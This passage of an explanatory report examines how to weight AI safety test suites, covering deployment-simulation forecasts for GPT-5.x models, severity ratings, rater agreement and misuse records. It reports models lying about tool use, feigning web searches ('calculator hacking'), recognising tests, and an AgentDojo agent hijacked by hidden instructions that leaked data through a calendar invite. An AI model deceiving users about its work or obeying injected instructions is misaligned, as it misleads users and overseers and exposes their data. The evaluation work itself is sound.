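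1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance. They keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes the next reply in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
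4. The researchers add anything new to their list of categories, fix the grader's instructions for each category, and count how often each one occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates with the forecast.

Random sampling weights each cell by its share of traffic. If 9% of messages fall in a cell, about 9% of the sample will too, and nobody needs to define the cell or estimate its share. Messages are sampled individually, so a conversation with fifty user messages has fifty chances of entering the sample.

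The method measures failure rates rather than coverage. It has categories for bad replies but not for the situations that lead to them. It can therefore detect failures in situations that no tester thought of, but it gives readers no list of cells to check for gaps.

The candidate writes only one reply in each conversation, and the earlier replies come from the older model. If a model gradually becomes less safe over a long conversation, as the three models Salmani and Lewis tested did, one reply at the end of another model's conversation may not reveal the decline. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments.

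### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with replies from the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Another language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included forbidden content, such as sexual material involving minors, and deception, such as claiming to have finished work that had not been done. The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

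Some of the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
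| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast caught a threefold rise in lying about tools but missed a 2.5-fold rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods cover nine categories of forbidden content. Over three releases, rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in thirteen cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of twelve of these changes (92%), and the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven (54%).

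Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts were for extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the tests could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right on nine of ten comparisons and the Challenging Prompts on seven, a much smaller lead. On all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate hardly changed, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16.

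The simulation did less well against a simple forecast that assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but the difference in average score was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). One reason is that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A forecast is most useful in those categories, but a developer cannot know before release which ones they will be.

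Williams and colleagues registered their original predictions on 6 March 2026, before ChatGPT users had GPT-5.4, and these did not significantly beat either baseline. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. The new predictions did significantly better than the Challenging Prompts on estimated rates. They later corrected an error that had made the Challenging Prompts look worse than they were, which reduced the advantage and left a p-value of 0.047. They say this result should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results.

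The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the prompts and the model were both correct, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the replay. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect replay, the worst error from using GPT-5.2's prompts would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was the software that generated the replies. It differed from the live service's software, and they have since changed it.

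This gives some support to traffic weights, because the previous model's traffic was a reasonable guide to the next model's. The support is weaker for models that use tools, because their behaviour depends on web pages and files that change, and a replay has to imitate these. In a separate experiment on coding agents, OpenAI used a language model to simulate the tools. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool use, a second model could not distinguish real runs from simulated ones better than chance.

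Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that model's release. But the evidence comes from a retrospective test of one fairly common behaviour.

Another advantage of real prompts is that models rarely recognise them as tests. GPT-5.2, when asked whether a conversation was an evaluation, answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It answered yes at least 98.9% of the time for the coding, mathematics and alignment tests in the comparison. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, results from those tests would overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

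### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their anonymised chats. The team used each of three models to regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

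Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from uncommon ones, but not to tell which of two similar rates is higher.

Outside researchers are at a further disadvantage because OpenAI's graders also read the model's private reasoning when judging deception. When graders did not have this reasoning, the average WildChat error for deception and related categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, since all of its conversations took place on ChatGPT.

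### Challenging and representative prompts

A system card is a developer's report of the tests it ran on a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives safety results for forbidden content in two tables. The first covers Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly. The second covers representative prompts, which an early version of Deployment Simulation produced from ordinary GPT-5.2 traffic. From the representative prompts, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies will comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. On the Challenging Prompts, 21.0% of the model's replies in the harassment category were unsafe.

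Both figures can be correct because they have different denominators. The 21.0% is a fraction of replies to prompts chosen to provoke harassment, while the 47 in 100,000 is a fraction of replies to all prompts, most of which have nothing to do with harassment. The Challenging Prompts results and the rates that Williams and colleagues measured after release show that no fixed factor converts one into the other.

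| Category | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | Unsafe replies in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |

Harm categories even rank differently on the Challenging Prompts than in real use. GPT-5.4 failed three times as often on harassment as on sexual content in the Challenging Prompts, but violations involving sexual content were more common in use. A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate of such violations in use fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000.

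The two tables correspond to debug testing and operational testing. OpenAI uses the challenging set to measure progress on difficult cases and warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the same warning about tests on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI uses the representative set mainly to check that a new model has not become much worse in ordinary use.

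A tester calculating F = Σ w·f cannot take w from traffic and f from difficult prompts, because the result would describe a service whose users send only the hardest prompts in every cell. Zhao notes that a tester can use difficult prompts to estimate reliability after correcting for how much more often they appear in the test than in use. That correction requires knowing how often they appear in use, which a list of known failures does not show.

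### Messages, conversations and people

Traffic shares depend on the unit the tester counts, such as messages or conversations. In the five-cell example, which counts messages, long English conversations about self-harm make up 9% of traffic. If these conversations have 30 messages each and all the others have three, they make up only about 1% of conversations. Counting conversations instead of messages barely changes suite A's coverage, from 99% to 98.9%, but lowers suite B's from 10% to 2.1%. Neither unit is wrong, but a reader who sees only "10% of traffic" cannot tell which one the tester used.

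Figures OpenAI published in October 2025 show the same difference in real data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced changes made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. According to Torre News' *Over a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The same report gives a separate figure of 0.05% of messages.

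Of roughly 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* makes the same conversion and also reports that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The 0.05% cannot be converted in this way because it is a percentage of messages, so multiplying it by 800 million users to get 400,000 people would be wrong. A conversion would need the number of messages that users send. If the average user sent 30 messages a week, for example, 0.05% of all messages would be 12 million a week, or ten for each of the 1.2 million people. The figure of ten assumes that both percentages count the same signs, which they may not.

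If the percentages count the same signs, the cell's weight is three times as large by users as by messages. Shares of users seem better suited to harms that develop in one person over many messages, such as a worsening suicidal crisis, while shares of messages suit harms that a single reply can cause. Severity must use the same unit as the weight, because multiplying a severity per failed message by a share of users does not give an expected harm.

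Shares of users also do not add up to 100%, because one person can appear in many cells. Splitting a cell can therefore raise its total weight, which does not happen with shares of messages. For example, if a tester splits self-harm into suicide and self-injury, a user who mentions both counts twice. OpenAI cautions that its categories overlap and that the numbers are rough estimates, according to The Decoder.

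### What the logs leave out

OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations cover only part of what people do with its models. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, all conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other developers build the models into their own products.

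Some of these exclusions protect users or follow from technical limits, but they affect the weights. An untested cell lowers coverage, but traffic missing from the logs has no weight, so leaving it untested does not. A suite could cover 99% of the recorded traffic without a single prompt containing an uploaded document. The missing traffic may also differ from the recorded traffic in the ways that matter most for safety. People with something sensitive to discuss have more reason than others to choose a temporary chat or withhold their data, although these logs cannot show how often they do.

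Usage also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within a single model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions during the same period may explain part of this. They had sampled from long periods to include a wide range of uses, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

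Even recent traffic comes from the old product. The factor of 2.5 that OpenAI attributes to outdated prompts comes from a single move between similar models, and OpenAI warns that past traffic may be a poor guide after a major product change, a new tool or a world event. If a new model can operate a user's browser and the old one could not, few of the old conversations will contain a request to do so. Random sampling also misses rare failures, which in OpenAI's experiments means those that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

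Traffic also depends on how well the model already works, because people who get useless answers have little reason to keep asking. A Yoruba speaker who tried Qwen3 32B, which understood few of Anyanwu and colleagues' Yoruba prompts, would probably soon switch to English or to another model. The logs would then contain very little Yoruba, and a tester who took weights from them would conclude that Yoruba hardly matters.

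The five-cell example shows how large the distortion could be. The low-resource language cell has 0.99% of messages. Suppose that poor service has discouraged people from sending nine-tenths of the messages they otherwise would. With those messages included, the cell would have about 9% of the traffic. Suite A's coverage would fall from 99% to 90.9%, and suite B's would rise from 10% to 17.4%. These numbers are invented, and the real size of the effect is unknown, but poor service in a cell clearly reduces its weight, so testers have less reason to examine it and developers are less likely to learn that it needs work.

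Long conversations may have a similar bias. A conversation reaches its fiftieth message only if the user wanted to continue, so the long conversations in the logs leave out users who quit earlier because the model upset them or failed to help. For languages, at least, a tester can look for missing users by comparing each language's share of traffic with its share of the service's intended users. If the share of traffic is much smaller, the tester has reason to give the language more weight than its traffic alone would justify.

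## Weights taken from severity

Traffic records show how often people use a cell but not how much harm a failure there would do, so somebody has to estimate the severity. In the five-cell example, traffic share alone gives the biological weapons cell a weight of 0.0001, and the cell matters to the score only because of its assumed severity of 100,000.

### What a severity rating describes

A severity rating can describe the worst plausible harm in a cell, the expected harm of a failure there, or the harm done by one response a tester observed. Suppose that 99 of every 100 failures in the fraud cell do no harm because the fraudster gives up, and the remaining one does 1,000 units of harm. The worst plausible harm is then 1,000 and the expected harm is 10. The severities in the five-cell example are expected harms, so multiplying them by traffic share gives a harm per message.

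A weight can be based on either the worst plausible harm or the expected harm, but the rater has to use the same one for every cell. If someone rated fraud by its worst case and the other four cells by expected harm, suite A's coverage would rise from 51.6% to 95.0% and suite B's would fall from 88.1% to 9.1%.

A rating of an observed response cannot be used as a coverage weight, because it exists only after testing. An untested cell would have no responses to rate and therefore no weight, so leaving it out of the suite would not lower its weighted coverage. These ratings are useful for describing the severity of the failures a suite finds.

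In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four raters with lived experience of disability rated the severity of 175 prompts on disability before seeing any responses. They gave each prompt three ratings, for how quickly someone would need to respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. Kim and colleagues did not combine the three, because dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequence, while denying someone the right to vote may pose no immediate physical danger. The raters later judged whether three models' responses to the same prompts were harmful. A prompt's severity explained only about 1% of the variation in whether the response was harmful, so testers cannot use severity to predict where a model will fail.

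A tester could also weight cells by severity alone and ignore traffic. In the five-cell example, suite A would then score 0.1% and suite B 99.99%. Such a score depends almost entirely on whether a suite tests for biological weapons.

### Ranks and quantities

Most severity ratings are ranks, for instance from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains the problem with doing arithmetic on ranks. Numbers on an ordinal scale, such as places in a race, show only order, while on a ratio scale, such as weight or distance, 10 is ten times 1. Multiplication is meaningful only on a ratio scale. Krisper observes that people would hesitate to multiply the words "high" and "moderate" but readily multiply the numbers that replace them.

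Suppose a rater gives the severities in the five-cell example the ranks 1, 2, 3, 3 and 5, and a tester multiplies these by traffic share. The products are 0.70, 0.40, 0.27, 0.0297 and 0.0005, which add up to 1.4002. Suite A's coverage is now 97.8% and suite B's is 21.4%, although the rater put the cells in the right order. The biological weapons cell's share of the total weight falls from 44% to less than 0.04%.

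There is no special reason to number the severity levels from 1 to 5. Any increasing series of numbers keeps the cells in the same order, but each series gives a different score.

| Numbers given to the five levels | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 97.8% | 21.4% |
| 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 | 92.7% | 60.1% |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 85.5% | 80.3% |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 | 51.6% | 88.1% |

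A tester who knows only the order of the severities therefore cannot say which suite has the higher coverage.

The series in the second row comes from *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021). Britain's National Risk Register sorts hazards into five levels of likelihood, each five times as likely as the one below, but its 2017 edition numbered the levels on its scales 1, 2, 3 and so on. In two online experiments reported in the paper, with 2,699 people in total, participants compared flood risks more accurately when the labels grew as steeply as the quantities they represented. Plain ranks can therefore mislead readers as well as distort calculations. But steeper labels help only if someone knows how steep they should be, which is hard to determine for severity.

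Averaging ranks causes a similar problem. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and saw one another's answers between rounds. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" meant up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million.

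Assuming current practices continue, the average rank was 3.49 for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 3.44 for false or misleading information, but the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for the first and 12.8% for the second, with slightly overlapping confidence intervals. If the top level is thousands of times worse than the middle one, most of the expected harm comes from the chance of catastrophe, and the average rank does not show this difference. Asking for a spread of probabilities, as Saeri and colleagues did, at least preserves it. A tester could not use their figures directly as cell weights, because they describe harm to society over five years and not the harm from one failed response.

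*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing harm from AI, uses ordinal severity ranks because raters have different perspectives and because the distance between psychological, financial and physical harm may not be measurable. Saeri and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they had to put deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy on one scale. They concede that "authoritarian lock-in" might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths on the same level of their scale.

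This is a good objection to made-up ratios, but it applies equally to a weighted total, because a weighted total needs ratios. A tester who accepts the objection can report coverage separately for each level. In the five-cell example, suite A tests every cell at levels 1 and 2, one of the two cells at level 3, and none at level 5. Suite B tests no cells at levels 1 and 2 and every cell at levels 3 and 5. This is longer than a single percentage, but it uses only the ranks.

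### Risk matrices and risk priority numbers

A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority, such as low, medium or high, to each combination of likelihood and severity levels. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically and concluded that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

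One fault he describes is range compression, in which very different risks receive the same rating. If level 5 in the five-cell example means a severity of 10,000 or more, 10,000 and 100,000 are both level 5. The crossover at 17,100 is within that level, so two raters could agree on every rank and still prefer different suites.

Cox also showed that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse events tend to be rarer, a matrix can rank risks worse than random guessing. Safety testing for language models probably has this pattern, since people send far more rude messages than requests for help with weapons. The five-cell example also has this pattern.

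Ratings can overstate or understate the importance of a rare event. Krisper repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the larger spill would rank as the greater risk because of its higher severity rating. But the smaller leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. The matrix exaggerates the importance of the rarer spill because its top frequency rating covers both leaks. In the five-cell example, the ranks understate the importance of the rarer events because they shrink a 100,000-fold difference in severity to a fivefold one and leave the traffic shares unchanged.

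Failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product could fail, has a similar weakness. Engineers rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) criticises this for treating ranks as quantities and for giving the same number to very different failures. For example, a fault that occasionally kills someone might be rated 10 for severity and 2 on the other two scales, which gives it a score of 40. A rattle in every car might get the same score, with 2 for severity, 10 for occurrence and 2 for detection.

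Defenders of these methods argue that a rough ranking is better than none. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) calls the numbers "nonsense", but he accepts part of this defence. Replying to readers' comments, he says that he never uses the method, but that going through it before production, when no data exist, can reveal something the engineers have overlooked. He says this "beats the alternative of doing nothing". Sutherland and colleagues likewise note that risk managers often use a matrix as a prompt to think about what might happen and what they could do about it.

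Wheeler recommends keeping the three ranks and sorting by severity first, then occurrence, then detection. One reader, Tom Hopper, said his teams compromise by grouping failures into those that could injure or kill, those that would annoy customers, and those that are barely noticeable, and using risk priority numbers only within each group. According to Sensemore's *fmea rpn calculator*, a vendor's guide, the car industry's newer handbook has replaced the multiplication with a look-up table so that a low rating elsewhere cannot cancel out a high severity.

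Sorting by severity puts a failure rated 8 for severity, 1 for frequency and 1 for difficulty of detection above one rated 7, 9 and 9, even though the second is almost as severe, happens far more often and is much harder to detect.

These arguments support using ranks to decide which cells of a safety test suite to test first, but not multiplying ranks by traffic and publishing the result as a coverage figure. Testers need only an order to decide where to start, and a mistake in that order does limited damage if they keep working down the list.

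### Grading what an agent did

Much recent work on language models grades the severity of observed behaviour. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the behaviour of agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and file storage. Owiredu-Ashley objects that most tests record only whether an attack succeeded. Such tests count one success whether an agent saves an attacker's note in the user's own folder or gives the attacker permanent access to a confidential document.

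His scale has seven levels, from L0 to L6, and an episode's level normally depends on the worst action the agent took for the attacker. He tested it on office tasks from AgentDojo, where hidden instructions in emails or documents are meant to take over the agent. The table gives the number of GPT-4o mini episodes at each level. Spotlighting is a defence that marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and the tool filter removes dangerous tools. Each defence has its own comparison runs.

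| Worst outcome | No defence | Spotlighting | No defence | Tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: no harmful effect | 15 | 19 | 28 | 54 |
| L1: attempt blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L2: reversible, affects only the user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L3: irreversible, affects only the user | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| L4: reaches another party or shared data | 30 | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| L5: gives someone new access | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
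| L6: a chain of increasingly harmful actions | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes | 50 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Attack success rate | 48% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

With the tool filter, the agent reached L4 in one of the 55 episodes (2%), although the benchmark counted every attack as stopped. The agent could no longer send email, so it passed on the message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark recorded a successful defence because it was checking for an email.

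This one case is enough to show that a zero can be wrong, but it is weak evidence about how often such leaks happen. Owiredu-Ashley also argues that spotlighting made the worst outcomes more common while reducing successful attacks, but the increase was from one episode to three at L5 and L6, which could easily be chance. He acknowledges that the study covers one set of tasks, one type of attack and few severe episodes, and he could run the tool filter on only one company's model. The other three models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed at L0 throughout.

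The levels are also only ranks, and they don't measure how much damage an action does. Inviting a stranger to a lunch event and emailing out a company's entire customer list are both L4. Permanently deleting the user's only copy of a thesis is L3.

The levels describe actions that an agent has already taken, so testers cannot use them to weight cells before a test, but they can use part of the method. To calculate the levels, Owiredu-Ashley listed the tools that can change something and noted whether each tool's effects are reversible, whether they can reach other people and whether they grant access. The list gives the highest level that a single action with each tool could reach. For example, sharing a file can reach L5, while deleting one can reach only L3. A tester can work out this worst plausible harm from the tool's description before running any prompts.

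### Severity for particular users

The same response can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects safety ratings. They collected answers to ordinary health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one, based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

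The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without user profiles and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with the profile of a highly vulnerable user. For users of medium vulnerability, the health answers fell to about 4 and the financial answers hardly changed. Scores for users of low vulnerability stayed the same or rose slightly. The pattern was similar for all three models.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues found that adding up to five facts about the user's circumstances to each question did not close this gap. This was true both for the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention and for those that professionals considered most relevant.

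The study is exploratory, and the researchers did not check the model's ratings against human ones. Its scores also combine severity, likelihood and safeguards, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from severity. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but a drop is what one would expect.

A cell's severity is therefore an average over the people who use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten messages in the cell for long English conversations about self-harm comes from someone in acute crisis. Suppose also that a failure does 910 units of harm to someone in crisis and 10 units to anyone else, which gives an average of 100, as in the example. If suite A's prompts represent only people who are not in crisis, they cover 90% of the cell's messages but 9% of its harm. Dividing the cell by whether the user is in crisis would lower suite A's coverage from 51.6%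 to 15.5%, but this is possible only if the taxonomy has a category for the user's situation.

### How well raters agree

If raters give very different severities, a weight depends on who supplied it. Krippendorff's α, a common measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. By Krippendorff's rule, data with an α below 0.67 are too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

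The raters who scored the disability prompts for Kim and colleagues had low agreement on the three severity scales (α = 0.43 to 0.56). When they rated how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 5, one rater's median was 2 and another's was 4. Yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Each rater also gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own disability, so the choice of raters affects the weights.

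Severity rankings from different language models are similarly consistent. For *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other agents that act in the physical world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 separately scored hazards from 1 to 10, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.94. Human judgements matched the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs. Each pair spanned two severity levels, which made the task easier, and a third model's judgements matched the order in only 84% of such pairs.

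Agreement is much worse for mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models after a 90-minute joint practice session. Their α for the severity of potential harm was −0.001. Across all the scales, they disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention deficit disorder. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were applying different principles, so more practice might not have improved their agreement. One mainly asked whether a response could hurt someone, another whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited people from different cultures.

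The psychiatrists also rated how likely the harm was, and these ratings correlated with their severity ratings at 0.914. They seem to have formed one overall impression of risk and recorded it twice. If so, multiplying the two ratings would count that impression twice. The same could happen with any weight that combines severity and likelihood ratings from the same raters.

α can be near zero even when raters give similar ratings. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), panels of nine English speakers and nine Spanish speakers rated the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. Their α was 0.533, but another agreement statistic, Gwet's AC2, was 0.974 for the same ratings. Most of the responses were harmless, and when nearly everyone gives the same rating, α treats most of the agreement as chance. This may also explain part of the psychiatrists' result, since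 their ratings typically differed from the average by only about half a point. Reports of agreement on severity should therefore include the raw percentages of agreement as well, as Ford and colleagues do (71% in English and 74% in Spanish).

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), where people also rated harmful responses, most disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and almost none were extreme. This is reassuring if the levels are only ranks, but if each level stands for ten times as much harm as the one below, two raters who differ by one level differ tenfold in the harm they assign.

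Model graders judge whether a response is harmful more reliably than how harmful it is. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which covers Indian languages, found that a model and human raters consistently agreed more on whether a response was safe than on its score on a five-point severity scale. *MHSafeEval* (2026) describes its model's severity scores for counselling conversations as closely aligned with expert judgement, but the two experts gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the comparison cannot show whether the model distinguishes a 3 from a 5. Even on the yes-or-no question, Cohen's κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

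Graders agreed most on Owiredu-Ashley's scale for agents. Three language models graded 188 episodes with an α of 0.91, perhaps because it is easier to establish that an agent deleted a file than that a reply was unkind. But 94 of the episodes were at L0 and 79 at L4, so the models mainly had to distinguish harmless episodes from ones that reached another person. They graded all three L6 episodes as L4.

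Experts tend to agree least about the risks that matter most to weighted coverage. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted disagreed most about the chance of catastrophic harm, especially for risks with no historical record. The biological weapons cell, which has the largest weight in the five-cell example, covers such a risk. Even so, a panel whose estimates of its severity range from 50,000 to 10 million could agree on suite B, because every estimate is above the crossover.

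## Weights taken from the likelihood of misuse

A severity rating describes how bad the harm would be if the model failed. Some harms, such as fraud and weapons attacks, also require a person who sets out to cause them, so a tester may want to give more weight to the cells where more people try. The likelihood of misuse is harder to measure than traffic share because people who misuse a model usually try to hide it.

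### Attempt, failure and harm

"Likelihood of misuse" can mean three different probabilities: that someone attempts the misuse, that the model fails when they do, and that the failure leads to harm. The expected harm in a cell depends on all three:

H = a·f·h

Here a is the number of attempts, f is the failure rate and h is the average harm from one failure. h already includes the third probability, since the fraud cell's severity of 10 allows for the many frauds that cause no harm. Multiplying the severity by one in a hundred to account for those frauds again would give the cell a hundredth of its proper weight.

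The weight to set before testing is a·h. The suite is supposed to measure the failure rate, so including an earlier estimate of that rate in the weights can make the coverage figure circular. In the five-cell example, suppose an earlier test found the same failure rate in cells 1 to 4 and no failures in ten biological weapons prompts. Multiplying the weights by those rates reduces the biological weapons cell's weight to zero, which raises suite A's coverage from 51.6% to 92.2% and lowers suite B's from 88.1% to 78.7%. Suite A now scores higher than suite B because the cell it skips no longer counts, although a model that fails one time in four would still pass ten prompts in a row about 6% of the time. Testing that cell further would not raise either suite's coverage score.

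An outside estimate of f can help a tester decide where to look first. Stoelinga and Timmer use one this way when they calculate remaining risk from the chance that a fault is present. The estimate is a problem only when it is used as a weight in the coverage figure, because if it is low, the tester can skip checking whether the estimate is right.

Attempts at misuse are also distributed differently from traffic, since many people who ask about dangerous pathogens are students or nurses. Suppose one in ten messages about biological weapons comes from someone who means harm, and that a failure with anyone else is harmless. The tester can multiply the cell's share of traffic, 0.0001, by the average severity across all its messages, 100,000. The tester can also count only the attempts, which make up 0.00001 of all traffic, and multiply by the severity per attempt, 1,000,000. Both methods give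 a weight of 10. Multiplying the share for attempts by the severity averaged over all messages wrongly gives a weight of 1, and suite A then overtakes suite B by 85.5% to 80.3%.

In the self-harm cells, the person at risk is usually the user, so there may be no attacker to count. A misuse likelihood of zero would remove these cells from the total, so in these cells *a* has to be the number of messages in which a failure could hurt someone.

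### What developers' threat reports record

The most detailed public evidence about attempted misuse comes from the companies that run the models. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks of accounts between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

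These reports show that particular kinds of misuse happen, which helps in deciding whether a cell belongs in the taxonomy, but they are poor evidence of how often each occurs. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so a crude scam that ten thousand people attempt is less likely to appear than an ingenious one that a single group attempts.

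The weights also depend on which report the tester uses. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover scams, covert influence operations and one instance of "virtual targeting". A tester who took weights from them would give biological weapons a weight of zero, but would give them a positive weight using Anthropic's report.

Another Anthropic study comes closer to a count of misuse. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of how attackers operate. The study includes only banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to assess thoroughly, so any techniques that leave more detail behind than others will be overrepresented.

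Undetected misuse is a bigger problem. Suppose two cells each have 100 attempts at misuse, and a company's detectors catch 50 in the first and 5 in the second. A tester who relied on the records would weight the first cell ten times as heavily, even though attempts were equally common in both. The company may have no good estimate of either detection rate. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, so the data underrepresents any misuse that both tend to miss.

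Banning users distorts later records. Once a company closes an account, attempts from that account stop, and the cell shows fewer attempts even if the user has only gone elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI described an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that had come back after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Each company then sees only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless.

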